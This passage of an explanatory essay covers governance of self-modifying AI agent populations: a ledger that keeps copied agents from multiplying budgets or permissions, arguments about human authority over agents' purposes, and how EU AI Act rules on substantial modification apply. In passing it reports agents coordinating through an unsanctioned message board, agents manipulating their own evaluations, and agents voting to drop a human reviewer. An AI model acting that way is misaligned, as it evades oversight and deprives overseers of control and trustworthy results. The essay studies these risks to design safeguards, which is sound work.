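Budgets and permissions, like votes, multiply when an agent creates new versions of itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and run in one place at a time. It produces two improved versions of itself, and a reviewer finds that each stays within the original agent's permissions. If each version inherits those permissions, the pair can spend 200 units and run in two places at once. One version might also keep the right to read sensitive data while the other keeps the right to send data outside, so together they could leak data that neither could leak alone.

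Zhu and Wang therefore move the decision to a ledger outside the agents' control. Each new version, or "generation", gets a fresh number, a record of its single parent, and its own allocation. The ledger applies these rules:

- Replacement: it activates the new generation and shuts out the old one in a single step, so a crash can't leave both with authority.
- Copying: it shuts out the parent and divides what the parent has left. A permission that only one holder may have goes to at most one copy.
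- Rollback: an owner may restore old code, but the restored agent counts as a new generation and does not get back anything its predecessors spent.
- Revocation: if the owner revokes an ancestor's authority, every descendant that depends on it loses its own, including a copy that was offline at the time.

For budgets, the ledger checks that

total already spent + total still held by active generations ≤ original grant.

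Suppose an agent with 100 units spends 30 and then splits in two. The copies can receive 40 and 30. The first copy spends 10 before its owner finds that it is faulty and restores the original code. The restored agent can have at most the 30 units that the faulty copy had left. The total is then 40 spent and 60 held, which is still 100. Without the ledger, restoring the original code might also have restored the agent's full budget.

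An agent also can't approve its own successor. Approval must come from somebody the proposer does not control, and the same agent under a second name does not qualify. If an owner wants to give a family of agents more authority than it started with, somebody independent must issue a new grant, and only after every active generation has been shut out.

The companies could treat each vote as a permission that only one agent can hold, so that an agent that splits in two passes its vote to at most one copy. This would stop a family of agents from gaining votes by copying, but company D could register a second, unrelated family, so the companies would still need to attach votes to owners.

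Zhu and Wang prove that their rules conserve authority, given ten assumptions. They also tested 32 decisions in two versions of the software, and all 64 results matched the expected ones, with 28 requests allowed and 36 denied. A separate checker rejected all 28 records they had deliberately falsified. These tests show that the software follows its rules in the chosen cases, but not how it would fare against capable agents looking for a way around it. The prototype also does not verify who is calling it, which a real system would have to do.

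The most demanding assumption is that every important action passes through the ledger's checks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents under test had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. A ledger can deny a budget to an agent that joins such a board, but it cannot account for what agents do through a channel it does not control.

### Who decides what the system is for

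A ledger can keep agents within their authority, but it doesn't determine what they should use that authority for. Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over a group of agents' collective purposes and the risks the group may take. Agents can choose how to pursue those purposes without asking a person each time. The people in charge must answer to those their decisions affect.

Törnberg's reason is that a group can become more capable without serving better ends. The agents in the July 2026 incident achieved more by working together, but they also organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. An experiment can measure how well agents keep to a given objective, but it cannot determine whether the objective is legitimate, which somebody with the standing to do so has to decide.

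Törnberg uses scientific research as an example. Today a funding body often decides in one step which problem matters, which method looks promising and which researchers get the money. With autonomous research agents, people could choose the problems and reward independently checked progress, and let the agents choose the methods. Törnberg runs a journal for such agents, MoltJournal, which records decisions in a public log and holds persistent operators accountable. MoltJournal illustrates the proposal, but there are no results yet comparing it with another arrangement.

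Purposes and methods are harder to separate than this suggests. If the purpose on the shared processor is to keep the average wait below 20 minutes, a method such as "short jobs go first" also determines whose work waits, which is what the companies disagree about. Agents free to choose any method could meet the target by making company D wait all morning. The companies' managers would therefore have to limit the methods too, for instance by setting a longest permitted wait for any company.

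Saying that "people" should decide also leaves open which people. The managers of the four companies could agree on rules that suit all of them but harm their customers. Törnberg's second requirement, that those in authority answer to the people affected, is meant to prevent this, but it needs a procedure. At a minimum, customers would have to learn of any change that affects their data and be able to complain to somebody outside the four companies.

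There are serious arguments for letting agents decide more. Agents see a change in demand within seconds, whereas a committee may meet once a month. In Pitt and colleagues' simulation, institutions that revised their sharing rule at every step survived conditions that ruined those with a slow outside authority. People can also misuse a veto. A manager who controls every important rule might keep an outdated one because it benefits their own company, and entrenchment would make that harder to correct.

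Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adds an evolutionary argument that supports part of this case. Harré adapts the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection at several levels. In its simple form,

*w̄* Δ*π̄* = Cov(*w*<sub>*g*</sub>, *π*<sub>*g*</sub>) + average over groups of Cov(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>, *π*<sub>*i*</sub>).

Here *π* is performance, *w* is fitness (how much a group *g* or a member *i* grows or gets copied), and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right is large when better-performing groups grow faster. The second is negative when the members that contribute least to a group grow fastest within it. For example, many shared processors might each have their own rules. An agent that hogs a processor gains an advantage there, but owners move their work to processors with fewer hogs. Cooperation spreads if the owners' moves have a stronger effect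 than the hogs' gains. Rules such as graduated sanctions help by reducing what an agent gains from hogging, and groups that can revise their rules will discover more rules of this kind.

The argument explains well how useful rules could spread without a central designer. It gives less reason to trust those rules, because selection favours whatever makes a group grow. For example, a processor that cut its waits by skipping checks on customer data would also attract more work. Harré aims to align people and AI across all levels of an organisation, and the framework does not show that agents could operate safely without human authority.

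The case for self-government is therefore strongest for rules whose effects fall on the agents' owners, show up quickly and are easy to reverse, and weakest for rules that affect people without a vote or determine who can correct a mistake. The rules of the shared processor could be divided on this basis as follows.

| Rule | Who may change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Queue order and turn limits, within a range | The agents, by vote | They notice changes in demand first, and can undo an error the next day |
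| The permitted range and the measure of success | The companies' managers | These decide whose work waits |
| Who has a vote, and the majority required | The managers, unanimously | A temporary majority could otherwise make itself permanent |
| The log, the right of appeal and the means to stop the system | The managers, with the consent of an outside auditor | Whoever controls these can hide or prolong a mistake |
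| Protection of customers' data | Nobody below the legal minimum; managers may add to it | Customers have no vote |

The agents could still propose changes to any of these rules, but they could not put them into force themselves. If they noticed that one company was waiting for hours because of how success was measured, the managers would want to hear about it.

### When EU law treats a change as substantial

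The law already limits what agents may change alone in some systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people qualify for credit, but probably not managing a queue for computing jobs.

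Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

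Suppose a group of agents screens job applicants and can amend its own rules. The table shows how the definition applies to four possible amendments. A regulator might judge some of them differently.

| Amendment | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read applications in a different order, with no effect on results | Probably not | Compliance and purpose stay the same |
| Agents raise the pass mark within a range the provider assessed and documented | Probably not | The provider planned the change |
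| Agents stop sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer | Probably, if unplanned | It affects human oversight |
| Agents start using the scores to choose employees for dismissal | Probably, if unplanned | It changes the system's purpose |

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Artikis's design would suit this provision well. It permits only 21 combinations of rules, so a provider could assess each one and let the agents move among them. If agents may rewrite a constitution in their own words, the provider cannot list every possible version in advance. It could assess limits that every amendment must respect, but would then have to show that those limits are enough to keep the system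 compliant.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. A deployer that lets its agents vote on new rules could become responsible for a new assessment even if no employee approved the change. The Act does not mention groups of agents with different owners, so it may also be unclear which company made the modification. The companies could settle this by contract, but the contract would not bind a regulator.

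Most of these duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Dropping the human reviewer, as the agents voted to do, could be such a change, so the deployer would need to hold back their amendment until somebody had checked it.
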